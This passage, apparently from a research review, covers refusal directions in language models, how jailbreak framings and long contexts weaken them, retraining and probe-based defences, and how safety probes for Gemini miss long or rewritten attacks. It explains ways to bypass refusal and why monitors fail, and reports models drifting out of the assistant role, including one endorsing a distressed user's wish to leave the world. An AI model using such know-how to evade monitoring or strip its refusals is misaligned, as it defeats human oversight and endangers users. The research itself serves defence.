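The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone is the set

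R = { λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

where the b's are vectors at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The search aims for cones in which every direction passes both tests. The researchers found such cones in several dimensions, which is more than one direction can account for.

The number of directions in a cone still isn't the number of mechanisms, since most of the directions are mixtures of the others. Even the vectors at right angles may not be separate mechanisms, because later layers can use the value along one to change the value along another. Suppose an activation has a value of 3 along direction a and 2 along direction b. Because the two are at right angles, removing a leaves the 2 along b untouched at that layer. But if a later MLP block reads the value along a, doubles it and adds the result to b, the value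 along b becomes 2 + 6 = 8 in the normal run and stays at 2 when a is removed.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore use a stricter criterion called representational independence. Two directions are independent if intervening on either one does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations, including in later layers. They report several refusal directions that meet this criterion and conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

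How far this finding supports separate mechanisms depends on what "mechanism" means. If a model had two complete routes to a refusal, it would still refuse after one was removed. The search selects directions whose removal is enough to make the model answer, so the directions in a cone look more like several things that refusal needs at once than like a main system and a spare. The criterion for independence also applies to signals, not to the components that write them, so the same attention heads could produce two independent directions. And a direction found by optimisation may control refusal under intervention but carry little of the signal in an ordinary run, a doubt that also applied to the alternative IOI circuits.

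### What jailbreak framings do to the two signals

A jailbreak framing gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three classes of framing in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: giving the model a persona, rewording the request, and hiding the request in code. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the end of the template. They also computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's response.

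| Framing | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | Active | Active | Strong |
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The three classes clearly differ before the answer begins. During the answer, the persona and rewriting cases look much like plain harmful requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, too late to change its response. The team plotted each class at the response token where its signal peaked, which may somewhat exaggerate the strength of the late signals.

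Zhao and colleagues had seen part of this pattern with a different set of attacks. They used the harmfulness score to classify prompts that had succeeded as jailbreaks. The score was positive for 91% to 100% of prompts with optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an algorithm appends to a request. It was positive for only 42% to 75% of persuasive rewrites, so rewriting seems to weaken recognition of harm in both studies. For handwritten framings, the nearest match to personas, the score was positive in every case for Llama2 and Llama3 but in only 53.5% of cases for Qwen2, so the effect of a type of attack on the score depends partly on the model.

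The rewriting result is odd because the model complies even though refusal is active before the answer. The choice of layer may explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge only in late layers, so the team compared the attacks at layer 27 of 32. But in the closely related Llama3-Instruct-8B, adding the refusal direction had worked best at layer 11. By layer 27, whether the model refuses may already be determined, and activity along the direction there may not influence it. The full profiles show the same signatures across a band of layers, but only the band where the two directions are distinct.

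### Different mechanisms or one that fails to trigger

Early evidence suggested that different jailbreaks have similar effects inside the model. Ball and colleagues reported in 2024 that a vector computed from one class of jailbreak could reduce the success of other classes, even when the prompts had little in common. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) analysed seven jailbreak methods and found that the methods move harmful activations outside a common "safety boundary". The researchers attribute disagreements between earlier accounts to samples that were too small.

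Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured the refusal direction under six attacks, including optimised suffixes, persuasion, automated rewriting and scrambled word order. All six reduced its activity compared with plain harmful requests, by up to 83%. The drop under rewriting seems to contradict the HARC result, which used the same rewriting method, but Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers, while Chua and colleagues looked at late ones. A signal that is weak in the middle of the network and recovers near the end could produce both results.

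Coalson and Hong also ran a causal test, though on only one model and one attack. A version of Gemma2-9B with extra refusal training still answered 82% of harmful requests when the attack scrambled their word order. The attack cut activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction during generation reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The steps after the refusal direction were therefore intact. The test doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

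These results favour a single refusal mechanism that different framings prevent from activating in different ways. A persona stops the model's recognition of harm from leading to refusal. Rewriting the request or presenting it as code makes it look less harmful at the stage where the model would normally recognise the harm.

To find out whether a jailbreak framing changes the mechanism behind refusal, researchers would have to study jailbreaks that fail, because successful ones produce no refusal. They could test whether a model that refuses despite a persona depends on the same direction as when it refuses the plain request. Leong and colleagues come closest to answering this. They used probes to track harmfulness at the template tokens in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under failed attacks, the signal began low, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near its usual value for harmful requests.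 Under successful attacks, it rose only a little. The refusals under failed attacks therefore seem to involve the usual signal, which arrives later than normal. Removing the direction under failed attacks would be a stronger test than probing.

The distinction between the failures still matters when building a monitor. A monitor that measures harmfulness at the end of the request could catch many persona prompts but would miss much of the rewriting and code. A monitor that measures refusal at the template would miss the persona prompts.

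### Training refusal to survive the loss of a direction

A model can have several refusal directions and still answer most harmful requests after one is removed. Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary chat models are "fail-open", meaning that one fault is enough to make them comply. In four models, removing the difference-of-means direction raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%.

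Their remedy is to train a model to refuse without the directions it already uses. It repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, using the gradient method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the model's activations on harmful prompts, at every layer and token.
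3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The second step uses the projection

h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are vectors of length 1, at right angles to one another, that span every direction found so far. With a single direction, this is the removal formula from the language experiments. The model runs without any removal once training is over.

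The table shows average success over the six attacks. The last two columns give the share of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless prompts answered before | Harmless prompts answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
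| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Three of the attacks were optimised directly against the retrained models, so their low success rates don't come from reusing prompts optimised before retraining. Retraining made some models refuse slightly more harmless prompts, and Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B refuse many more. The increase might be larger on unfamiliar prompts, since the training data included 200 other harmless prompts from the same benchmark.

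After the new training, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across all models. The rate was 2.1% with the best competing defence, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations. The difference was not statistically significant, but the competing defence made models refuse harmless prompts more often. On Gemma2-9B, attacks that scrambled word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time after the new training.

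Coalson and Hong tested whether refusal in the trained models is redundant, examining Llama3-8B most closely. Adding any one of three directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless requests, so each can trigger refusal alone. Removing all ten directions together raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a control model, trained with only the latest direction removed each time, the success rate rose to 97%.

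The control shows that the effect depends on removing every earlier direction during training. But the 1% figure also means that the trained model can refuse without any of the ten directions, so it must have another way to produce refusals. Five of the ten were close to inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds of training taught the model to refuse by nonlinear means that their search can't detect, but they don't claim to fully explain why the method works. A new search of the finished Llama3-8B did find one direction whose removal let 17% of harmful requests through, compared with 93% in the original model.

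The five active directions behaved as intended under attack, and no attack switched off all five. Optimised suffixes weakened all of them by 10% to 15%. Automated rewriting and a method that evolves a misleading preamble weakened the first two directions by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%.

Coalson and Hong tested only models that answer without a reasoning stage, and they used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful. An attacker who could try 7,200 random variations of each request still eventually succeeded on 14% of requests against the trained Llama2-7B and 12% against the trained Gemma2-2B, down from 98% and 82%.

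Spreading refusal across several directions doesn't make a model spread the decision to refuse over more tokens of its answer. If an attacker can write the first words of the answer, the point at which the model normally decides to refuse has already passed. Against this kind of attack, the trained Llama3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, even though it was the most resistant of the five models to jailbreak prompts. Three of the other models gave harmful answers at most 5.5% of the time.

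Two other defences act during the answer. Leong and colleagues took a harmfulness probe from the template tokens, ran it on each response token and added the harmfulness direction whenever the probe detected harmful content. This cut the success rate of automated rewriting attacks from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama-3-8B. These figures don't show how many harmless answers the defence would interrupt. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that harmfulness and refusal become active together, both before and during the answer. Average attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 in each of their two main models. Their training also included examples of written refusals, so the coupling may not account for the whole reduction.

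## Internal directions followed through conversations and long contexts

Most of the refusal experiments measured a model's response to a single short request, but a deployed chatbot may get the same request after thirty turns of conversation or at the end of a long document. A monitor that reads a direction in the model's activations works only if the direction still represents the same thing that late in the context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

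### Fitting a factuality direction

They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google. They collected yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and had a language model rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. "Yes" and "no" were then correct equally often, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart.

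The team gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream as the model processed the answer. The recordings therefore include answers Gemma would not have given itself. The team then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to predict from the activations whether an answer was true. The regression's weights define the factuality direction.

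The regression gives each answer a score φ, which is higher for answers that it classifies as true. The margin score adds up the gaps between true and false answers:

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

Here a_i⁺ is the true answer to question q_i and a_i⁻ is the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If they score −1 and 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3, because the false answer now lies closer to the "true" end of the direction.

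### Opposite day

The first test used a conversation of three short exchanges. The user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees in a scripted reply, and two questions with wrong answers follow. In one, the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun.

Before the conversation, the direction cleanly separated true and false answers to new questions. The instruction weakened the separation, and the two examples reversed it, making the margin negative. A direction fitted on ethical questions also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3-14B, with noisier data.

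In an ordinary prompt, the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so a direction fitted on such prompts could track either. In the opposite-day game the two differ, and the direction tracked the expected answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelling each answer by whether it was true. The new direction had to classify an answer the same way whether or not the model was playing the game.

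### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The team then tested the refitted direction on two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange about whether an AI is conscious. The other was a role play in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The team replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the AI's replies, and asked it yes/no questions at different points.

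In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The pattern was fairly consistent across layers from about a third of the way through the model, where the direction first became reliable. The chakra conversation is the clearer test, because the true answer about a model's consciousness is open to dispute.

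Gemma's own answers changed too. The table shows the share that were correct.

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every question about chakras wrongly, and the direction tended to classify those wrong answers as true. This is a failure of transfer rather than mechanism switching in the strict sense, because the behaviour changed with the context. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use the direction as a lie detector.

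Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- **Gemma's own replies.** The team repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write the other side. The margin reversed in much the same way.
- **An argument.** In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth with the side that Gemma was playing.
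- **A correction.** At the end of the chakra conversation, the user asked the model to review its replies for problems, and the scripted reply criticised them. This one exchange moved the margin a good part of the way back, though not to a positive value.
- **Fiction.** When the user asked for a story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares Gemma's name, had a larger effect, but still much less than the conversations did.

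The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a weaker reversal. The 4-billion version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it uses context less.

### Steering with opposite effects

The factuality direction comes from activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. The answer is already in the text by then, so changing those activations can't change it. To test causation, the team fitted a different direction that predicts, at the token just before the answer, whether the right answer is "yes". They added this direction to Gemma's activations with no earlier context and again after each full conversation.

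With no context, the added vector made "yes" more likely, as intended. The same vector made "no" more likely after the chakra conversation but still favoured "yes" after the consciousness conversation. The later layers must therefore have responded to the vector differently after the chakra conversation. The team compared only the start and end of each conversation, so the turn at which the effect reversed is unknown. The result is not direct evidence about the factuality direction, which the team had fitted at a different token.

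### Three readings of the reversal

In the debate, the margin reversed whenever the speaker changed, and one critical exchange undid much of the effect of the chakra conversation. Both results count against the most dramatic reading, that the conversation changed the model's representation of what is true, because such a change should last until the model gets some reason to reverse it. The weak effect of the stories counts for less, since fiction gives a reader little reason to change their mind about the facts.

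A second reading is that the direction tracks what the model's current role would assert. This predicts that the margin should change with the speaker but not with who wrote the script, and that a narrator's story should have little effect. It also predicts stability for general facts, because a mystic and an ordinary assistant would say the same thing about sound in a vacuum. All four results fit, and Lampinen and colleagues favour this reading. The fall in accuracy on questions about Gemma's identity, to 63.3% after the chakra conversation, also fits, because a character that calls itself a god may not say that it is a language model.

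The third reading is that the probe never measured factuality, only something that usually goes along with it. The opposite day game showed this for the first version of the direction. The refitted version may not be much better, because the two versions gave similar results on both conversations. Refitting evidently made the direction insensitive to that one game without isolating truth from everything else. The second and third readings can both be true, because a direction that tracks a role's assertions doesn't measure factuality.

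To separate them from the first reading, researchers would need to know whether some other direction still distinguishes true from false answers after the chakra conversation. The team fitted their directions only on general questions. A better test would be to train a probe on true and false answers from many role plays, then try it on a new role and topic. Success would mean that the model still represents the truth somewhere, while failure could mean either that the information is gone or that a linear probe can't find it.

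The team also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent results on yes/no pairs. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of general questions correctly without context. After a long conversation, these directions often did worse than chance even on general facts, although the regression showed that the information was still there. A probe can therefore fail in a conversation even when the model's representation of the facts hasn't reversed.

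The stability of general facts is also partly due to how the team chose the layer. One criterion was how well the regression classified general questions within the conversations, which favours layers where those questions stay stable. The layer-by-layer results reduce this concern, but the number of conversations is small.

### Drift away from the assistant role

The role reading would be easier to test with a separate measure of the role a model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 characters, such as a jester, a lawyer or a ghost, and averaged its activations over its responses to a set of questions. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the model's default assistant to get a direction called the assistant axis. A high value along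 this axis means the model's activations resemble those of the default assistant.

Adding a vector that pointed away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt a character fully. For example, the vector led Qwen, in the role of an economist, to claim that it was born in São Paulo. So the direction affects which role a model plays, at least under intervention.

The team simulated ordinary conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models acting as users. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily and eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

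This drift probably happens because the position mostly follows the user's latest message, rather than through a slow build-up. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This explanation would predict such a gap, since the size of the movement also depends on the message before the latest one. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, because it affects what the user writes.

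In another of the team's conversations, a jailbreak told Qwen to play a broker of illegal information, and its position on the axis dropped. The user later asked for several ordinary explanations, which brought its position back to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied with the earlier ones. So a role that suppresses refusal can wear off within a conversation, much as the critical exchange partly restored Gemma's factuality margin.

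Position on the axis also predicts harmful replies, but only moderately. The team had Qwen play a role, then asked it a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant on the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies as the demon.

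Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum value τ along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant direction scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the value of h along v. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3 along v when the value is 2 and changes nothing when the value is 7. In Qwen and Llama, applying this at several layers cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability tests. The team chose the layers and τ using these same tests, so performance on new ones could be worse.

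No experiment has yet combined the two measures. If the role interpretation of the factuality results is right, Gemma's position on an assistant axis should fall as the margin for chakra questions reverses, and keeping that position from falling should prevent the reversal.

### A refusal signal after one more turn

Not every internal signal is so sensitive to conversation. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, built a safety method that intervenes only when a model's activations align with its refusal direction. They computed that direction from harmful requests alone, by subtracting the average activation on those that the model answered from the average on those that it refused. The signal is the average alignment over all L layers:

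s(x) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(h_l(x), v_l)

where h_l(x) is the activation at the last token of the input and v_l is the refusal direction at layer l. The method intervenes whenever s is above zero.

The team tested the signal on 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was positive for 93.0% of the requests when they were sent alone and for 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on a related subject and the model's reply, a net drop of 7 requests. The rate fell from 94% to 88% for requests from one source and from 92% to 91% for requests from the other.

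This result is compatible with the reversals in Gemma. One harmless exchange gives the model no new role, and Gemma's representations of general facts did not reverse even in far longer conversations. The test is also coarse, because a signal could lose most of its strength and still be above zero. Kwon and colleagues call the setting minimal, and it does not test what happens after twenty turns, or after a few turns of role play.

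### Refusal rates as text accumulates

Most of the evidence on long contexts concerns behaviour alone. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave harmful tasks to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, although the paper gives the final figure as about 10% in one place and about half the starting rate in another. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

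These shifts may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved over the same range, and Grok's fell to zero, so both models were failing generally. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. They also couldn't rule out filters added by the companies that served the models.

*LongSafety* (2025) used meaningful text and also found differences between models. The share of safe responses from Llama 3.1 models fell continuously as the context grew. For GPT-4o, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The researchers built the shorter contexts from the paragraphs most relevant to a safety topic, so content changed along with length. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), most models still refused explicit harmful requests in long contexts. Refusals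 fell sharply when the models had to piece the harmful aim together from fragments, even though they could do this accurately for harmless aims.

None of these three studies measured activations, so they can't show whether a model that stops refusing still represents the harm, or whether the refusals that remain depend on the usual direction.

### Measured changes inside guard models

The most detailed internal measurements come from guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe for another system. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. The guards missed far more of these passages in longer texts.

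The team examined six guard models at the last input token, where the model makes its decision. The share of this token's attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and most of the lost attention moved to the surrounding text. The logit for "unsafe" also fell relative to the logit for "safe". The two changes were still correlated after the team controlled for length (partial correlation 0.65).

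As a control, the team filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage. Attention to harmful text rose with length, and the gap between the two logits did not shrink systematically, so the main problem is that the harmless text takes up attention. Length also has some effect of its own, since detection across all 15 guards still fell from 85% to 68% in the control.

Most of this looks like one mechanism with a weaker input. The 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention it received. Using a related measure, the team selected heads that favoured the harmful passage at every length. Strengthening these heads' attention to it raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to random heads did not help. But the selection rule favoured heads that behave consistently across lengths, so it could not have revealed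 a set that takes over only in long texts. The gain was also much smaller than the 22 points gained by removing all the harmless text.

Guards produce a label, and a chat model's refusal may work differently. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) provides a closer measurement. As the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the value along Qwen3-14B's refusal direction fell for harmful requests, but hardly for harmless ones. Reasoning text differs from a pasted document, so this still doesn't measure refusal signals under ordinary benign context.

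### Refusal signals during reasoning

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked a refusal probe's score through the reasoning that models write before they answer. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. When the team cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

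The team trained the probe to separate harmful requests that a model refused from ordinary chat, so the probe's high score during reasoning might reflect harmful content rather than an impending refusal. Zhao and colleagues found these two signals at different tokens. *First Token Matters* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In one model, the value along a refusal direction dropped at the start of reasoning on harmless requests too.

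Yin and colleagues got firmer evidence from an intervention. They found a small set of attention heads that lowered the probe's score at the closing tokens, and ablating about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. These models could evidently still refuse after reasoning, but certain heads suppressed refusal, as the negative name movers suppress the correct name in the IOI circuit.

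### Heads that retrieve distant text

To use a fact or an instruction from far back in a long document, a model has to find it and copy it forward. Wu and colleagues identified attention heads that do this and called them retrieval heads. These heads typically make up less than 5% of a model's heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). Researchers usually find them by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts, as it can with circuits.

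Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at single tokens instead. They hid a random string in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. They counted a head as active at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden string and was also the token the model produced next.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at least once. The sets of heads active at consecutive steps had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.28. The overlap with a fixed list of the top 20 retrieval heads was 0.35. So even within one prompt, the model copies successive tokens with partly different components.

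The model seems to draw on a fixed pool of roughly 100 heads and to use different ones for different tokens. Lin and colleagues argue against this because the overlap fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads. But a set of 13 active heads can't overlap with a list of 100 by more than 13/100, or 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list, so an overlap of 0.12 means that nearly all of them were.

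The ablations also fit this account. Switching off the heads active at each step did far more damage than switching off the same number from the top of the fixed list, some of which would have been inactive at that step. As the team switched off more active heads, others took over, including several from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 were off. The same ablation also did the most damage on questions that require combining several facts from a text, where the team counted a head as active if enough of its attention went to the relevant facts.

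The fixed list is still useful. In a further test, the model had access to only the passages that five chosen heads attended to. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.56 when the heads were chosen again at each step, compared with 0.51 when they were fixed. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed heads, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.50.

These experiments concern copying and question answering, as do the entity-binding results in which filler text weakened one way of finding an answer. It is still unknown whether refusal in a long context depends on the same heads. An experimenter could test this by placing a harmful request far from the end of a long prompt, switching off the heads active at the closing template tokens, and checking whether the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both disappear.

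## Probes tested under production conditions

A company could screen every request to its chatbot with a second language model, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe adds very little to that cost because it reads activations the chatbot computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini products.

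### Which inputs the probes had seen

Attackers and defenders often ask similar questions about computer security. The team therefore tested the probes on ordinary harmless traffic and on "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

The team used validation data to choose each probe's decision threshold and the best of 100 training runs. Some kinds of input appeared only in the final test:

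| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks, ordinary short traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks, ordinary long traffic | No | No | Yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one split, and even the familiar categories change between splits. For example, the ordinary traffic for validation contains no coding requests, while the test traffic contains only coding requests.

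The ordinary long prompts average over 900,000 tokens because the team placed entire code repositories before or after a coding request. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying request also appeared in the short training data.

The existing jailbreaks apply known tricks, such as appending a suffix, to short attacks. For automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a natural part of a story. An automated judge checked that the rewritten request still produced a harmful response.

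### Error rates for each kind of input

Each probe reads the residual stream at one layer halfway through the model and combines information from every token into one score. The mean probe averages a linear score over all tokens. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. The windowed probe, which the team selected for further experiments, scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. For comparison, the team prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the inputs.

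| | Mean probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, long training data | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
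| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The mean probe and the ordinary attention probe catch most short attacks but miss most long ones. The team's summary score partly hides this because it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The attention probe scores better (3.53%) than the cheaper model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.71%), even though it misses 88% of long attacks and Flash-Lite misses 55%.

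Some of these rates probably come from small samples. All the rates for multi-turn hard negatives are multiples of 1/61, so the windowed probe's 11.5% probably means seven of 61 conversations.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and 10 of them make up a request for help with an attack. A probe scores each of those 10 tokens at 8 and every harmless token at −1, and flags any prompt with a mean score above 0. The mean is (80 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, so the probe misses the request. If only 10 harmless tokens surrounded the same request, the mean would be (80 − 10) / 20 = 3.5, and the probe would flag the prompt.

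An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

score = Σ_j exp(a_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Here v_j is the score of token j, and a_j determines its weight. The real probes add up several such averages. If a_j is 2 for the attack tokens and 0 for the rest, each attack token counts about 7.4 times as much as a harmless one. The attack tokens then have 88% of the weight in the 20-token prompt, which scores 6.9, but 7% in the 1,000-token prompt, which scores −0.4. Training on short prompts does little to teach a probe weights extreme enough for a million tokens.

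Taking the maximum solves this problem, because the highest token score is 8 at either length. But a single misleading token can then cause a false alarm. If the word "exploit" in a harmless code comment scores 9, the probe flags the prompt, and a million-token prompt has many tokens that could cause the same error. When Kramár and colleagues took maxima in a probe they had trained with attention weights, it missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44.0% of the ordinary long prompts.

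As a compromise, the windowed probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest. With equal weights, the misleading "exploit" and nine harmless neighbours would average (9 − 9) / 10 = 0, while the 10 attack tokens would still average 8. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary long prompts, although it was trained only on short inputs and conversations.

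Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts what they say at one point, that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long inputs.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores, to try about 2,500 probe designs. This search arrived at pooling by maximum too. The final design missed 4.8% of the long attacks, but the search had used some long prompts to rank candidates, so this was not a test on an entirely new condition.

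The advantage of max pooling over mean pooling doesn't always grow with answer length. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared ways of detecting false statements in long answers, using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. When the limit on answer length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, max pooling's lead in Mistral-Nemo grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points. In another model, the lead was about one point at both lengths.

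### Three reasons a probe can fail

When a probe fails in a new context, a change of mechanism is only one of at least three possible causes:

| Cause | Scores at the harmful tokens | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes differently | They fall, or the information lies along another direction | Train a new probe in the new context, then intervene on the signal it finds |
| Pooling dilutes the signal | They stay high while the overall score falls | Score the harmful passage separately, using activations from the full prompt |
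| The probe learned a correlate | They follow wording or topic, whether or not the request is harmful | Use harmless rewrites that keep the wording, and harmful ones that change it |

The long-context result mainly supports dilution. Retraining the attention probe on long inputs cut its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the activations contain usable information about the attacks. That alone doesn't rule out a change in the model's computation, because the retrained probe might have found a different signal. The windowed probe is better evidence for dilution because it was trained on shorter inputs and, with different pooling, the same signal still worked on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

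Attention in these models reaches only earlier tokens, so when an attack comes at the start of a prompt, later text cannot change the activations at the attack's tokens. If a probe catches the attack alone but misses it when a code repository follows, the miss must come from how the probe pools activations across tokens. When the attack comes at the end, the model has already read the repository, so the activations at the attack's tokens could differ. The published error rates combine the three placements, but separate rates would help show whether the model's computation also changes.

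As with any probe, success here doesn't show that the model would refuse a long request through the same components as a short one.

Dilution can also happen inside the model, where changing the probe's pooling won't help. Chen and colleagues found that in guard models, harmless text draws the final token's attention away from a harmful passage. In their tests, detection fell from 76% to 25%. A probe that reads only the final token could fail in the same way. Checking the text in separate chunks improved the average result of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks.

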